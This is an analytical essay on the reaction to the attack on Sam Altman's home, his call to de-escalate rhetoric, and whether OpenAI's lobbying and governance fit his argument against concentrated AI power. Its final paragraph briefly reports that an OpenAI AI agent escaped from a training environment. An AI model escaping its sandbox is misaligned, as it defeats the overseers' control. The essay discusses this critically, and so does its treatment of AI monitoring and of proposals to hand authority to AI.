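In June his lawyers were asking for mental-health diversion in the state case, Maxwell reported. Diversion lets a California court suspend a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment, and later dismiss the charges. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he has a qualifying diagnosis. His public defender said afterwards that the defence was not pursuing diversion for now. The next step was a preliminary hearing on 19 August to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial.

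It is unclear whether that hearing took place on that date or what happened at it. As of December 2026, there is no known verdict in either case, so Moreno-Gama has not been convicted, and the account of what he did and wrote still comes from the prosecution. A trial could produce a record of what he read in San Francisco between 6 and 10 April, which is the evidence missing from the argument about the profile.

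## What "de-escalate the rhetoric" asks, and of whom

Altman asked that "we" de-escalate "the rhetoric and tactics" while the debate about AI goes on. He didn't say who "we" are. The only example of dangerous words in his post is the New Yorker profile, and he later took back his description of it. He could have been asking for at least four things:

- Nobody should threaten or attack people.
- People should stop describing their opponents as monsters or murderers.
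- People should make less alarming predictions about AI.
- Reporters should write less hostile articles about AI executives.

Altman's wording best fits a call to end threats and attacks, since "tactics" describes firebombs more naturally than magazine articles. But he also hoped for fewer "figurative" explosions, so he must have wanted something from people who would never hurt anyone. That was most likely less demonising language, because calling someone a murderer makes it hard to have the "good-faith" debate he welcomed.

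Altman's appeal doesn't seem to be a request for less alarming predictions. Just before it, in lines that Feiner quotes, he wrote that much of the criticism comes from "sincere concern about the incredibly high stakes" and is "quite valid". It would be strange to call a concern valid and then ask people to stop voicing it.

It is less clear whether Altman was asking for less hostile reporting. He did not mention the press in his closing lines, but his earlier remark about the "power of words and narratives" was about an article, and someone who had just read that remark could reasonably think he wanted reporters to go easier on him. However, he withdrew the word "incendiary", which weakens that reading.

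The appeal also ends a passage about the fights between AI companies, so "we" may well include OpenAI and its rivals.

### Newton's objection

Casey Newton wrote in Platformer that he struggled to understand what de-escalating the rhetoric would even mean. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. For a decade, the heads of AI companies have described AI as a possible catastrophe. Elon Musk spoke of "summoning the demon" in 2014, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that humanity "needs to wake up".
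2. Altman did the same for years, and some of that language is in the very post that calls for calm, where he writes that the fear of AI is justified.
3. The public increasingly believes them. In one survey, most voters thought that AI was advancing too quickly and that superintelligence would be mostly harmful.
4. Events support the warnings. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown security flaws in decades-old software.
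5. If humanity's existence may be at stake, we should expect people to "(non-violently) freak out".
6. A sudden request for calm therefore rings hollow when it comes from someone who helped to raise the alarm.

Newton thought OpenAI's lobbying made the request even more hollow. He also made clear that Altman's past warnings did not justify attacking him. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. That is a reason to check his evidence, though he also counted Anthropic's chief executive among the alarmists.

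Newton's argument is weakest in its claim about the post itself. Altman called the fear justified because society is going through an enormous change, and he mentioned new threats and a difficult economic transition, but not extinction. Mowshowitz made the opposite complaint, that "it will not all go well" leaves out the possibility of a disaster from which humanity cannot recover, and he called the line "cheap talk". Mowshowitz's reading is closer to the text. Altman's predictions were already much milder by April 2026 than they had once been, so Newton's argument has to rest mainly on the older statements.

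### The 2015 essay and the 2023 statement

Newton quotes both accurately. In his 2015 essay *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill every human. He wrote that a machine might do so without being evil, simply because it needed resources that people were using, just as we wash our hands without wishing bacteria any harm. He also wrote that it "may not be possible" for humanity to survive such a machine.

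Altman's essay has a heading on why readers should fear machine intelligence. He ended by criticising people who accept the danger but assume it will never arrive or is very far off. He called this "sloppy, dangerous thinking". So he wanted people to be afraid and thought those who weren't were being careless.

Newton quotes Altman's remark that humans "may go away" if they are no longer the fittest species, but leaves out what follows, where Altman says he feels "we should fight it". The omission makes Altman sound more resigned than he was.

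The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, from 2023, calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who were then at OpenAI. The Center wanted to make it easier to voice concerns about the most severe risks and to show how many experts took them seriously. By signing, Altman helped make extinction a more ordinary subject of public conversation.

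However, neither text contains an accusation against any company or researcher, and the 2023 sentence is calm even though it is about extinction.

Altman published the essay months before he co-founded OpenAI, which also counts against one popular explanation of such warnings. Malik thinks AI companies talk about catastrophe because it attracts money: "You need the fear to justify the funding." That may still be true of some later statements.

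### Can someone warn of disaster and still ask for calm?

The best reply to Newton is that warning people about a danger is different from inflaming them against a person. An engineer who reports that a bridge will collapse can, without contradiction, object when someone threatens the mayor. If Altman was asking people to give up threats and demonising language, his request doesn't conflict with anything he wrote in 2015 or signed in 2023, and people could still freak out peacefully, as Newton expects.

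This reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but it helps Altman less than it would help a bystander, because he is more like an engineer who says the bridge may collapse and keeps building it. People who believe him will naturally be angry with him, even though he never called anyone wicked. Altman can answer that others would build AI anyway and that the benefits are worth the risk. Both claims may be true, but someone who rejects them will take his warning as an admission that he is knowingly putting people in danger. The reply also doesn't justify his choice of example, since nobody has shown that the profile contained a threat or a call for hostility.

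Some people reject the distinction altogether. Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argued in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026) that belief in a looming apocalypse makes people more willing to take extreme action, because ordinary ethical rules seem not to apply at the end of the world. Her comparisons include the Islamic State and the "Unabomber" Theodore Kaczynski. She held industry leaders responsible for much of the apocalyptic talk, citing Altman's Senate testimony that his "worst fears" were of the industry doing the world significant harm. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) similarly argues that the apocalyptic framing is now dangerous in itself, including when it comes from chief executives.

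Abrams mentions a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans thought they were living in the end times. This counts against her argument, because if well over 100 million people believe that and very few of them attack anyone, the belief alone can't cause much violence. It might still matter for the rare person who is already close to violence.

Her advice is also hard to follow. She wants AI leaders to be open about risks but avoid "doomerism", and to rely on facts instead of fear. Someone who exaggerates the risks could do that, but the advice gives no guidance to someone who has studied the evidence carefully and concluded that AI will probably kill everyone.

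### Where Mowshowitz draws the line

Mowshowitz, who holds roughly that view, tried to give such people a rule. He asked them to drop certain phrases even if they think the phrases are accurate:

- calling people "murderers" or "evil"
- saying "what did you expect" after an attack
- saying that the AI companies "brought this on themselves"
- calling violence the "inevitable result" of nobody stopping the companies

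He would still allow other statements, provided the speaker believes them. People may say "if X, then Y" when they think Y is very likely given X (he suggests above 90%). They may also give their own estimate of the probability of doom, or call the creation of minds more powerful than ours a threat to humanity's existence. So he accepts "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as a claim about cause and effect, but objects to calling anyone who tries to build it a mass murderer, because that assigns moral blame.

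The rule is useful because people can follow it without hiding what they believe. Mowshowitz also cites the writer Andy Masley, who urged caution in describing particular people and drew a parallel with arguments about abortion. Many people in that debate also believe their opponents are responsible for a huge number of deaths, yet nearly all of them stay peaceful.

But blame doesn't explain the whole list. "What did you expect" is mostly a claim about cause and effect, and it is troubling because it makes an attack sound natural and so half excuses it. Banning every claim of that kind would also rule out useful warnings. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, wrote after the attack that if the industry does away with legitimate resistance, "the illegitimate alternative you're left with is firebombs." His prediction is close to the phrases that Mowshowitz wants people to drop, yet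 AI companies would do well to listen to it. Whether the speaker is warning about future violence or sneering at someone who has just suffered it probably matters more than the wording.

Mowshowitz also seems mistaken to accept calling Mythos a "weapon of mass destruction". Governments have gone to war over such weapons, so the phrase seems more likely to provoke somebody than "what did you expect". He did say he could be wrong about particular phrases.

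He also complained about the other side. Some X users mocked safety advocates for condemning violence, arguing that anyone who really expected extinction would resort to it. One wrote that people who believe in the danger and stay peaceful are "cowards". Another asked a campaigner why she didn't go and bomb a data centre. These may be the most dangerous remarks in the whole debate. A frightened person who reads them learns that violence is the test of sincerity, while the people writing them mostly don't believe in the danger and only want to win an argument.

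### What safety advocates said about violence

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, responded on the day of the attack. In *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" and wrote that violence and intimidation had no place in the conversation about AI. He didn't discuss anyone's rhetoric or make a case for regulation.

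PauseAI said more, partly because the accused man had used its chat server. The group's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". It reported that PauseAI's moderators had once flagged one of his messages as ambiguous and warned him. It also argued that the alternative to organised, peaceful movements is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", not silence.

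Mowshowitz disliked this last part because he thought that presenting PauseAI as the peaceful path, and the attack as a reason to have a thriving pause movement, risked inflaming things for little gain. The argument does sound a bit like "support us or expect worse". It may also be true, and Newton and Karpf made much the same point about democracy in general, but it was awkward for an interested party to make it that week. PauseAI's American branch could at least point to its own peaceful action. Its leader, Holly Elmore, told Fortune (2026) that when the attack happened she was on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress.

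Stop AI, a separate protest group, had a more direct exchange with the accused man. According to a CNN report carried by KRDO, a Colorado television station, the group said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him it would, and he stopped posting. Stop AI enforced the standard that Altman would later ask for, and kept talk of violence off its forum. But this apparently did not change the man's mind, and he left a place where others might have noticed what he was thinking.

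Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, objected to the idea that merely talking about extinction incites violence. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

Yudkowsky gave a fuller argument in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. When a state works well, he wrote, force comes from a short list of known sources whose rules even a fairly dim person can learn, so people can avoid it by obeying the law. He thinks the danger from AI may require laws of that kind, which he hopes would involve little actual use of force. Private attacks are not predictable in this way. An AI researcher can obey a ban, but can do nothing to be safe from strangers who each decide who deserves to die.

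Some advocates had also tried to prevent violence before the attack. *You can't trust violence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes phoning AI companies in 2025 to warn their security teams about Sam Kirchner, the former Stop AI leader who allegedly threatened OpenAI's staff that November.

Some of these statements are less restrained than others, but all of the groups rejected violence without qualification. If Altman was asking them only to reject violence, they had already done so.

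### Should reporters tone it down?

Journalists and their defenders took Altman's appeal as partly about them. The newsletter Stranger Than made their case by distinguishing inflammatory rhetoric, which stirs people up, from adversarial journalism, which questions people whose power most of us can't contest. If the stakes are as high as Altman thinks, how he runs OpenAI matters to the public. There is also a practical argument that when critical reporting disappears, conspiracy theories take its place and readers can't tell a documented concern from a smear.

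The case is sound for the profile. Mowshowitz agreed, writing that if the article was incendiary, it was because "the facts are incendiary". But the newsletter draws the contrast too sharply, because journalism can put someone in danger. After the gunfire on 12 April, the San Francisco Standard published an article about attacks on Altman's home that, according to an X user quoted by Mowshowitz, included the address and a picture of the exterior. Mowshowitz called this the most irresponsible reaction of all. The editors could easily have de-escalated by leaving out the address. The public gained nothing from knowing it, and omitting it would not have weakened any criticism of Altman.

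Karpf worried instead that Altman's plea tied the attacker to everyone who voices concerns about AI, and called it "a textbook strategic communication play". He pointed out that data-centre protesters who go to zoning meetings have almost nothing in common with someone who fears extinction. This is a fair warning about how people might use the appeal, but it is harsh on Altman, who called sincere criticism valid in the same passage. Karpf also generalises from one man when he writes of "Yudkowsky fans throwing molotov cocktails".

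### How OpenAI, its rivals and its critics spoke afterwards

OpenAI's own chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, tested the appeal. Within days of the post, Platformer reported on a memo in which she told employees that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and restriction, and on a belief that a few elites should control AI. "Our positive message will win over time," she wrote. She also accused Anthropic of inflating its reported annualised revenue by $8 billion, though Platformer explained that American accounting rules can allow either company's method.

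Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, replied that the company's leaders "should stop caricaturing Anthropic", because the caricatures encouraged tribalism when cooperation on safety was urgently needed.

Dresser's memo contains no threat, and sales chiefs often criticise competitors to their own staff. If Altman was only asking people not to threaten or demonise anyone, the memo barely went against his appeal. But if he also meant the fights between companies, one of his own executives ignored him. Dresser treated fear as a rival's marketing, when Altman had just called it justified. She also accused Anthropic of wanting a few people to have control, which is close to the ambition he had blamed for making people "do crazy things".

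Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, took the appeal in another direction. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he criticised two extremes, the "doomers" and people who promise that everyone will live in a beachside house and paint watercolours. He complained of extreme predictions that "haven't come to fruition" and wanted companies to explain why AI would be good for people and their families. Lehane was even-handed in objecting to the utopians too, but his request for less alarming predictions is the one that Altman's wording supports least.

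Rivals' statements disappointed anyone hoping for less alarming talk from the industry. By July, Abrams was citing a blog post in which Anthropic called for slower AI development worldwide to keep humans from losing control of AI systems. Anthropic may well be right about the danger.

Critics continued to criticize Altman personally. In late August, Tangermann (2026) called him "public enemy number one" in *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman*. The phrase is an idiom, not a threat, but it exaggerates, since many Americans in Verasight's April survey didn't know who he was.

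In October, Altman told Politico that the world should accept some "bad things" happening because of AI. He was answering a question about how OpenAI and Anthropic differ on safety, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening* (2026). He argued that the benefits justify some harm, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (2026). Critics responded with horror, and Common Dreams quoted one of them in its headline, *'Freaking Insane'* (2026).

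The remark is less shocking than it sounds, because almost any useful technology does some harm and Altman had already written in April that not everything would go well. He attacked nobody, so he followed his own request in its narrow sense. But many people heard one of AI's richest beneficiaries telling them to put up with its harms, and no wording would have made that easy to accept.

The next day, Aronoff (2026) argued in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* that it suits technology executives when the public discusses their opinions and character instead of how to regulate their companies. A long argument about tone could suit them for the same reason.

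### Threats since April

Nobody seems to have published a count of threats against AI executives since April. *Public AI Blow Back*, a post on an investors' forum, reproduces the opening of a Wall Street Journal report that such threats are rising. According to the report, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby on 15 April, five days after the attack on Altman's home. He carried an envelope marked with a senior executive's name and told a guard that he needed to warn someone and that the executive was "going to be killed". The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. The man may have been dangerous or may have sincerely believed he was helping.

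Rhetoric about data centres is better documented. *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), from the security think tank The Soufan Center, tracked posts about data centres, mainly on X and Reddit, from July 2025 to July 2026. Opposition surged in April 2026 and stayed higher afterwards. Hundreds of posts and comments contained threatening language, but these were a small fraction of the total, and many didn't look credible. Most direct threats of violence were against buildings and equipment, and only a small minority were against people.

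The surge began in the same month as the attack and Altman's appeal, but neither necessarily caused it. The researchers linked the peaks to particular stories. One of the biggest, in late May, was about Georgia residents who said that construction of a Meta data centre had contaminated their water. The figures also can't show whether the appeal did any good, because nobody knows how people would have spoken without it.

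The treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan announced her resignation in May, citing death threats, while a disputed data centre was being built there. Clara Broekaert, an analyst at the Soufan Center, said that people making threats increasingly name the officials who approve such projects, the Miami Herald reported. The newspaper also cited an April study from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, which found that grievances were shifting from executives to local officials, because data centres give AI a physical presence and concentrate its burdens in one place.

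These officials have much less protection than Altman, and most of them have never said anything about superintelligence. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, told Feiner that he didn't expect extreme rhetoric about AI to end. He suggested easing tensions by preparing for the changes AI will bring, such as by working out what support people will need if they lose their jobs. For the neighbours of data centres, the equivalent might be a proposal in Washington, described by the Soufan Center, to have state utilities consider charging data centres for the grid upgrades they need, so that households don't pay.

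## Whether the "ring of power" argument fits OpenAI's conduct

Newton thought people would be less likely to turn to violence if they could rein in AI companies through votes and laws. Altman supported something close to that in his ring of power argument, concluding that nobody should control AGI alone and that the democratic process should stay more powerful than companies. OpenAI has a long public record to compare with this argument, but the comparison depends on what kind of sharing the argument requires, because some ways of sharing AI would barely reduce the company's power.

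### Does giving people access share control?

Nobody in Tolkien's story shares the ring. The characters who deal with it best refuse it when they could have it, and the wizard Gandalf refuses because he knows he would want to do good with it. Altman uses the ring to mean an ambition, so the comparison isn't exact, but the point about refusal still applies. The best evidence that someone doesn't want sole control is that they gave up some control when they could have kept it. Statements of principle are weaker evidence because they are easy to make.

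An AI company could share at least three things:

- Access: people can use the models, but the company sets the price, decides what the models refuse to do and can cut anyone off.
- Ownership: people hold shares, or receive part of the profits through a public fund. Small shareholders rarely have much say in how a company operates.
- Authority: people outside the company can decide what it may train, when it may release a model and when it has to stop.

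The "ring of power" danger Altman describes is mainly about who has authority over AI. If one company trained the world's most powerful AI and let everybody use it, its chief executive would still have that authority.

OpenAI's plan of June 2026 emphasizes access. *Built for broad benefit*, by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), compares AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. The comparison works well for access, since people found uses for electricity that no power company had planned. But state commissions regulated electricity prices, and from the 1930s many rural areas got power from customer-owned cooperatives, so households did not have to rely on the power companies' good intentions. Altman and Pachocki list public oversight among the things that matter, but they say much less about it than about access.

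Access does spread some power. Someone with a capable AI can check a contract that a large company's lawyers wrote, or find the flaws in their own software before a criminal does. Access spreads more power if people can download the model and run it themselves, because the developer can't take the model back.

But access may matter less as AI improves. Altman and Pachocki expected the pace of progress to depend on AI doing AI research within a few years, and thought AI might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If they are right, the laboratory with the best research systems can use them to build better ones before customers get anything. Everyone might then have what the plan calls a "personal AGI" while one or two companies have far stronger systems.

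### Altman's best answer

Altman can reply that he proposed both individual empowerment and democratic control, not access alone. Each remedy addresses a weakness in the other. Widespread access makes it harder for a government or a company to be the only party with powerful AI, and elected governments can exercise authority over developers that customers lack.

He can add that several companies are competing to build AGI, so nobody has sole control now. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, he and Greg Brockman wrote that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". It does to some extent, because customers can leave a company that treats them badly, and a government with five suppliers is harder to bully than one with a single supplier. But competitors can have a common interest in weak laws, and each has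 a reason to hurry. A TechRadar writer who reviewed OpenAI's April principles wrote that distributing AI widely usually means shipping faster and reaching more users, which would make OpenAI more competitive.

Altman's answer is coherent in theory, but it depends mostly on democratic control. It works only if governments can refuse an AI company something it badly wants.

### What the early emails show

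Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' emails public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a lab that would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", a phrase he repeated in the 2026 post.

Altman has believed in spreading AI widely since at least 2015, so he did not invent the idea to answer the New Yorker. But at the time he combined it with a plan to build AGI first. That is close to the reasoning he later warned about, in which people decide that since someone will control AGI, it had better be them. Although the technology was meant to benefit everyone, he also suggested that five people, including himself and Musk, should govern it and decide the hard cases about how to use it.

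The dispute with Musk came two years later, when the founders were discussing a for-profit company that could raise more money. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with a majority of the shares and control of the board at first. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, told Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk says he expected his control to shrink quickly as investors and directors joined. Sutskever replied in effect that nobody should have to depend on that, and the talks collapsed. Musk left the board in 2018.

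These emails support Altman's claim that Musk wanted unilateral control and didn't get it. They are less clear about who "held the line". Sutskever wrote the best-known refusal, and he addressed part of it to Altman: "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you." He also asked whether AGI was really Altman's main motive. So two of the founders had doubts about both men's ambitions at that point. Their doubts fit the ring argument's description of how people behave around AGI very well, but they don't fit an account in which Altman was the one who resisted.

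The lawsuit also produced evidence of a simpler motive. In his private notes from 2017, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. This desire for wealth is different from wanting to control AGI, and Altman leaves it out of his explanation of the industry's "Shakespearean drama."

### The trial

The case came to trial in Oakland in late April 2026, less than three weeks after the post. Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted the court to award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure. He also asked for Altman's removal.

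The nine jurors heard three weeks of evidence and took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May and dismissed his claims. She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its promises.

OpenAI won completely, but the verdict provides almost no evidence about the "ring of power" argument. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the jury had to settle the time limit first. The jurors never decided whether the founders had misused Musk's donations or broken promises to him to enrich themselves, and they didn't need to decide who had wanted control in 2017. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that the trial had exposed the "flaws and outsize ambitions" of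 the few billionaires steering AI. This is roughly what Altman's argument predicts, though he is one of those billionaires.

### Who can overrule Altman?

OpenAI started as a charity partly so that nobody's private interest would control it. In 2017, Altman said, "The only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole." Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argued against a plan to end the charity's control of the business, quotes this remark. It also quotes Brockman as saying that OpenAI's goal was to make sure AGI goes well, not to be the one that builds it.

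OpenAI said it was changing its structure because it needed far more money than donors or its earlier arrangement could provide. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced that the charity would keep control. Under the structure it adopted that October, the charity appoints the company's directors and owns about a quarter of the shares. This part of the record can be read either way, because OpenAI tried to weaken an outside check but then accepted limits that public officials wanted, as a company working within the democratic process is supposed to do.

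Altman's removal in 2023 is harder to reconcile with his argument. In June 2023 he told an interviewer that no one person should be trusted with this technology and that it was important that the board could fire him. Five months later the board fired him, and he was back within days. His defenders can point out that nearly all the staff wanted him back and that he initially gave up his own board seat. Even so, the main safeguard he had offered against his own power failed the first time it was used. In the post, Altman apologised for his part in the conflict but proposed no replacement for that safeguard.

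In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, Altman discussed releasing an open model, meaning one that anyone could download and run, partly because it would discourage rivals from releasing something similar. An open model does put AI in more people's hands, and OpenAI released two in August 2025. But a company can also give something away so that nobody else can build a business on it. The email shows that Altman had noticed wide access could protect OpenAI's position, so a release of this kind is weak evidence that he wants to give up power. He may still sincerely believe in wide access, since people often have two reasons for what they do.

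### The laws OpenAI opposed

Newton wrote in Platformer that when legislatures tried to regulate AI, OpenAI "fought them at every turn". His examples all fit the post badly, but some fit much worse than others.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue over serious harm. OpenAI lobbied against the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In a public letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that the federal government should set rules on matters of national security. Musk, whom Altman portrays as wanting sole control, supported the bill.

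Kwon's argument is reasonable, because 50 different state laws could be a mess and California can't negotiate with China. It would be more convincing if federal rules had been on the way. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a federal agency to license powerful models, but by May 2025 he was telling senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but someone who opposes state laws because Washington should act, and then opposes the strongest form of federal action, leaves very little outside authority over them.

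OpenAI also lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. In 2022 it told European officials that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in itself, because the risk depends on how people use it. OpenAI said that officials had asked for its views and that it supported the law's aims. This is ordinary lobbying, and it can be read as fitting the "ring of power" argument or not. The argument about use was reasonable for GPT-3 but is much less reasonable for a model that can break into computer networks by itself. OpenAI later agreed to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta refused to sign, so "at every turn" is an exaggeration.

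The subpoena is a worse fit. In 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered a legal demand for documents to the home of Nathan Calvin, who also firmly condemned the attack on Altman's home. Calvin's small group, Encode, was supporting California's SB 53, a bill requiring large AI developers to be more open about safety. OpenAI said that Encode had intervened on Musk's side in the lawsuit, and that it wanted to find out whether Musk was funding or directing his supposedly independent allies. That is a legitimate question in a lawsuit. But Calvin said the demand also covered his private communications about SB 53, and Encode denied taking Musk's money. If his description is accurate, OpenAI's explanation doesn't account for the whole demand. Whatever OpenAI intended, such a demand from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would make a small charity hesitate to support the next bill.

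Newton's most recent example was an Illinois bill that OpenAI backed in spring 2026. It would have protected developers from liability for serious harm done with their models, provided they published safety reports and had not caused the harm "recklessly or intentionally". The bill fits OpenAI's usual argument for clear, predictable standards. This arrangement has some merit, since a developer can't foresee every misuse and fear of lawsuits might keep useful products from the public.

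But people can usually sue a company for mere carelessness, and this bill would have removed that right in the cases where the harm was worst. Courts are also one of the few outside authorities an injured person can turn to without first persuading a legislature. Of OpenAI's positions on legislation, this one seems the hardest to reconcile with Altman's view that companies should not have all the power.

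Brockman's donations are a separate matter because he used his own money, and Altman may not have been able to prevent them. Still, Brockman is OpenAI's president, and Wright puts his gift to Leading the Future at $50 million. The fund's first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Political donations are a lawful part of American democracy, but if one AI executive can spend that much to defeat the people who write AI laws, the democratic process is not obviously "more powerful than companies", or at least than the people who run them.

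### The promises of 2026

OpenAI has also made proposals that support the opposite conclusion. The earliest was the policy paper it released on 6 April, the day the profile went online. Hybrid Horizons' *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You* found the paper strongest on "redistribution after concentration" and weakest on preventing concentration. The paper proposed a public wealth fund to share the gains from AI, but had almost nothing on antitrust law or on who controls chips, data and computing power. It therefore fits only part of the ring argument, because it proposed sharing ownership broadly but included little about sharing authority.

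The principles of 26 April go further in words. OpenAI presents the future as a choice between a handful of companies controlling superintelligence and people holding power "in a decentralized way". Altman, who signed them, also expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and competitors to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". He conceded that OpenAI might one day have to trade some empowerment for more resilience, which partly answers the question the post left open of what to do when his two remedies conflict.

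The April principles don't repeat the merge-and-assist promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter. That was the company's clearest promise to refuse the ring, because keeping it would have meant deliberately giving up the race. Working with other projects for a period is a much weaker commitment. Under the "Adaptability" principle, OpenAI also reserves the right to revise its positions, provided it is open about when and why.

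The June plan contains the proposal that best fits the post. Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI projects and make it possible to slow them down. It would have authority over OpenAI. They wrote that commercial and national competition makes it hard for anyone to do this alone. That is true, but it also means that OpenAI gives up nothing until governments agree, which may take years.

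In an August podcast interview, Altman again worried that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI, and he said he wanted people to "deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). Three days earlier, OpenAI had launched a blog for its new Strategic Futures team. Dean Ball, who heads the team, opened the blog with James Madison's question about whether "parchment barriers" are enough against "the encroaching spirit of power" (Ball, *Introducing Intelligence Age*, 2026). Madison meant that a written limit on power doesn't hold unless somebody can enforce it, and the same criticism applies to OpenAI's principles.

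### The November argument over human control

By November 2026, the argument had moved from which people should control AI to whether people should control it at all. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view argue that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to let it decide would lead to avoidable deaths. They compare handing over authority to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer.

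Altman took the other side, saying on 18 November that he and Brockman agreed a handover would be a "terrible idea" (EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026)). He added that it could happen by accident as well as on purpose. Earlier that month he had said that if curing cancer meant losing "all agency and control and voice in the future", that was "a terrible sales pitch" (The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026)).

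Dario Amodei called it absurd to attribute to him the idea of surrendering free will. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, he thought letting AI govern would be terrible, but had mixed views about letting it complete whole tasks, such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused some unnamed chief executives of "vibes-based" positioning, saying that they repeated slogans about human control without changing their products.

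Amodei's charge has some force against Altman. In June Altman had promised to build an automated AI researcher, which is one of the more likely ways for people to lose control by accident, because they would understand less and less about how each new system was made. Altman would reply that he wants the researcher to stay steerable and accountable to people. That is a real difference of intention, but so far both companies are automating their own research. Amodei's position is weaker too because he had said in February that in "life-critical" cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI.

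Altman's stand in November is consistent with the post, but it doesn't follow from the ring argument. "People must control the future" rules out control by machines, but it would still allow three executives to command obedient superintelligent systems, which is the kind of world the ring argument is about. On this point Amodei was at least as close to the ring argument as Altman, since Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

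Altman and Brockman's statement of 30 November was more substantial. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control of its future. This is the closest Altman has come in his published writing to being willing to put the ring down. Such an agreement could also stop a leading company from turning a short lead into a permanent one.

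They suggested perplexity as the measure. It scores how well a model predicts text, and is roughly one divided by the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that typically gives the right word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about ten, and lower is better. Perplexity is easy to compute and tends to improve steadily as models get more capable. But language models have been better than people at predicting the next word for years, so the score doesn't directly measure how much smarter than people a model is. It also doesn't measure what a model can do with tools or in a large team of copies, and a company could improve its score by training on the test text.

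A bigger gap in the proposal, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, is that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They did say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Less than two weeks earlier, Brockman had named monitoring as an area that would need new technology, according to Сизов's (2026) Ukrainian report on the same 18 November appearance, *Сем Альтман застерігає від майбутнього*. If he was right, the first limit may not be far off.

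Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, joked that somebody ought to do something about AI progress, if only Altman knew who. The joke is a bit unfair, because one company that stops alone may just fall behind, and OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and it is probably the best example of OpenAI giving something up. But it came after one of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a training environment, and OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when to start again. Altman could change that without his rivals' agreement by giving an outside body the power to halt OpenAI's training.
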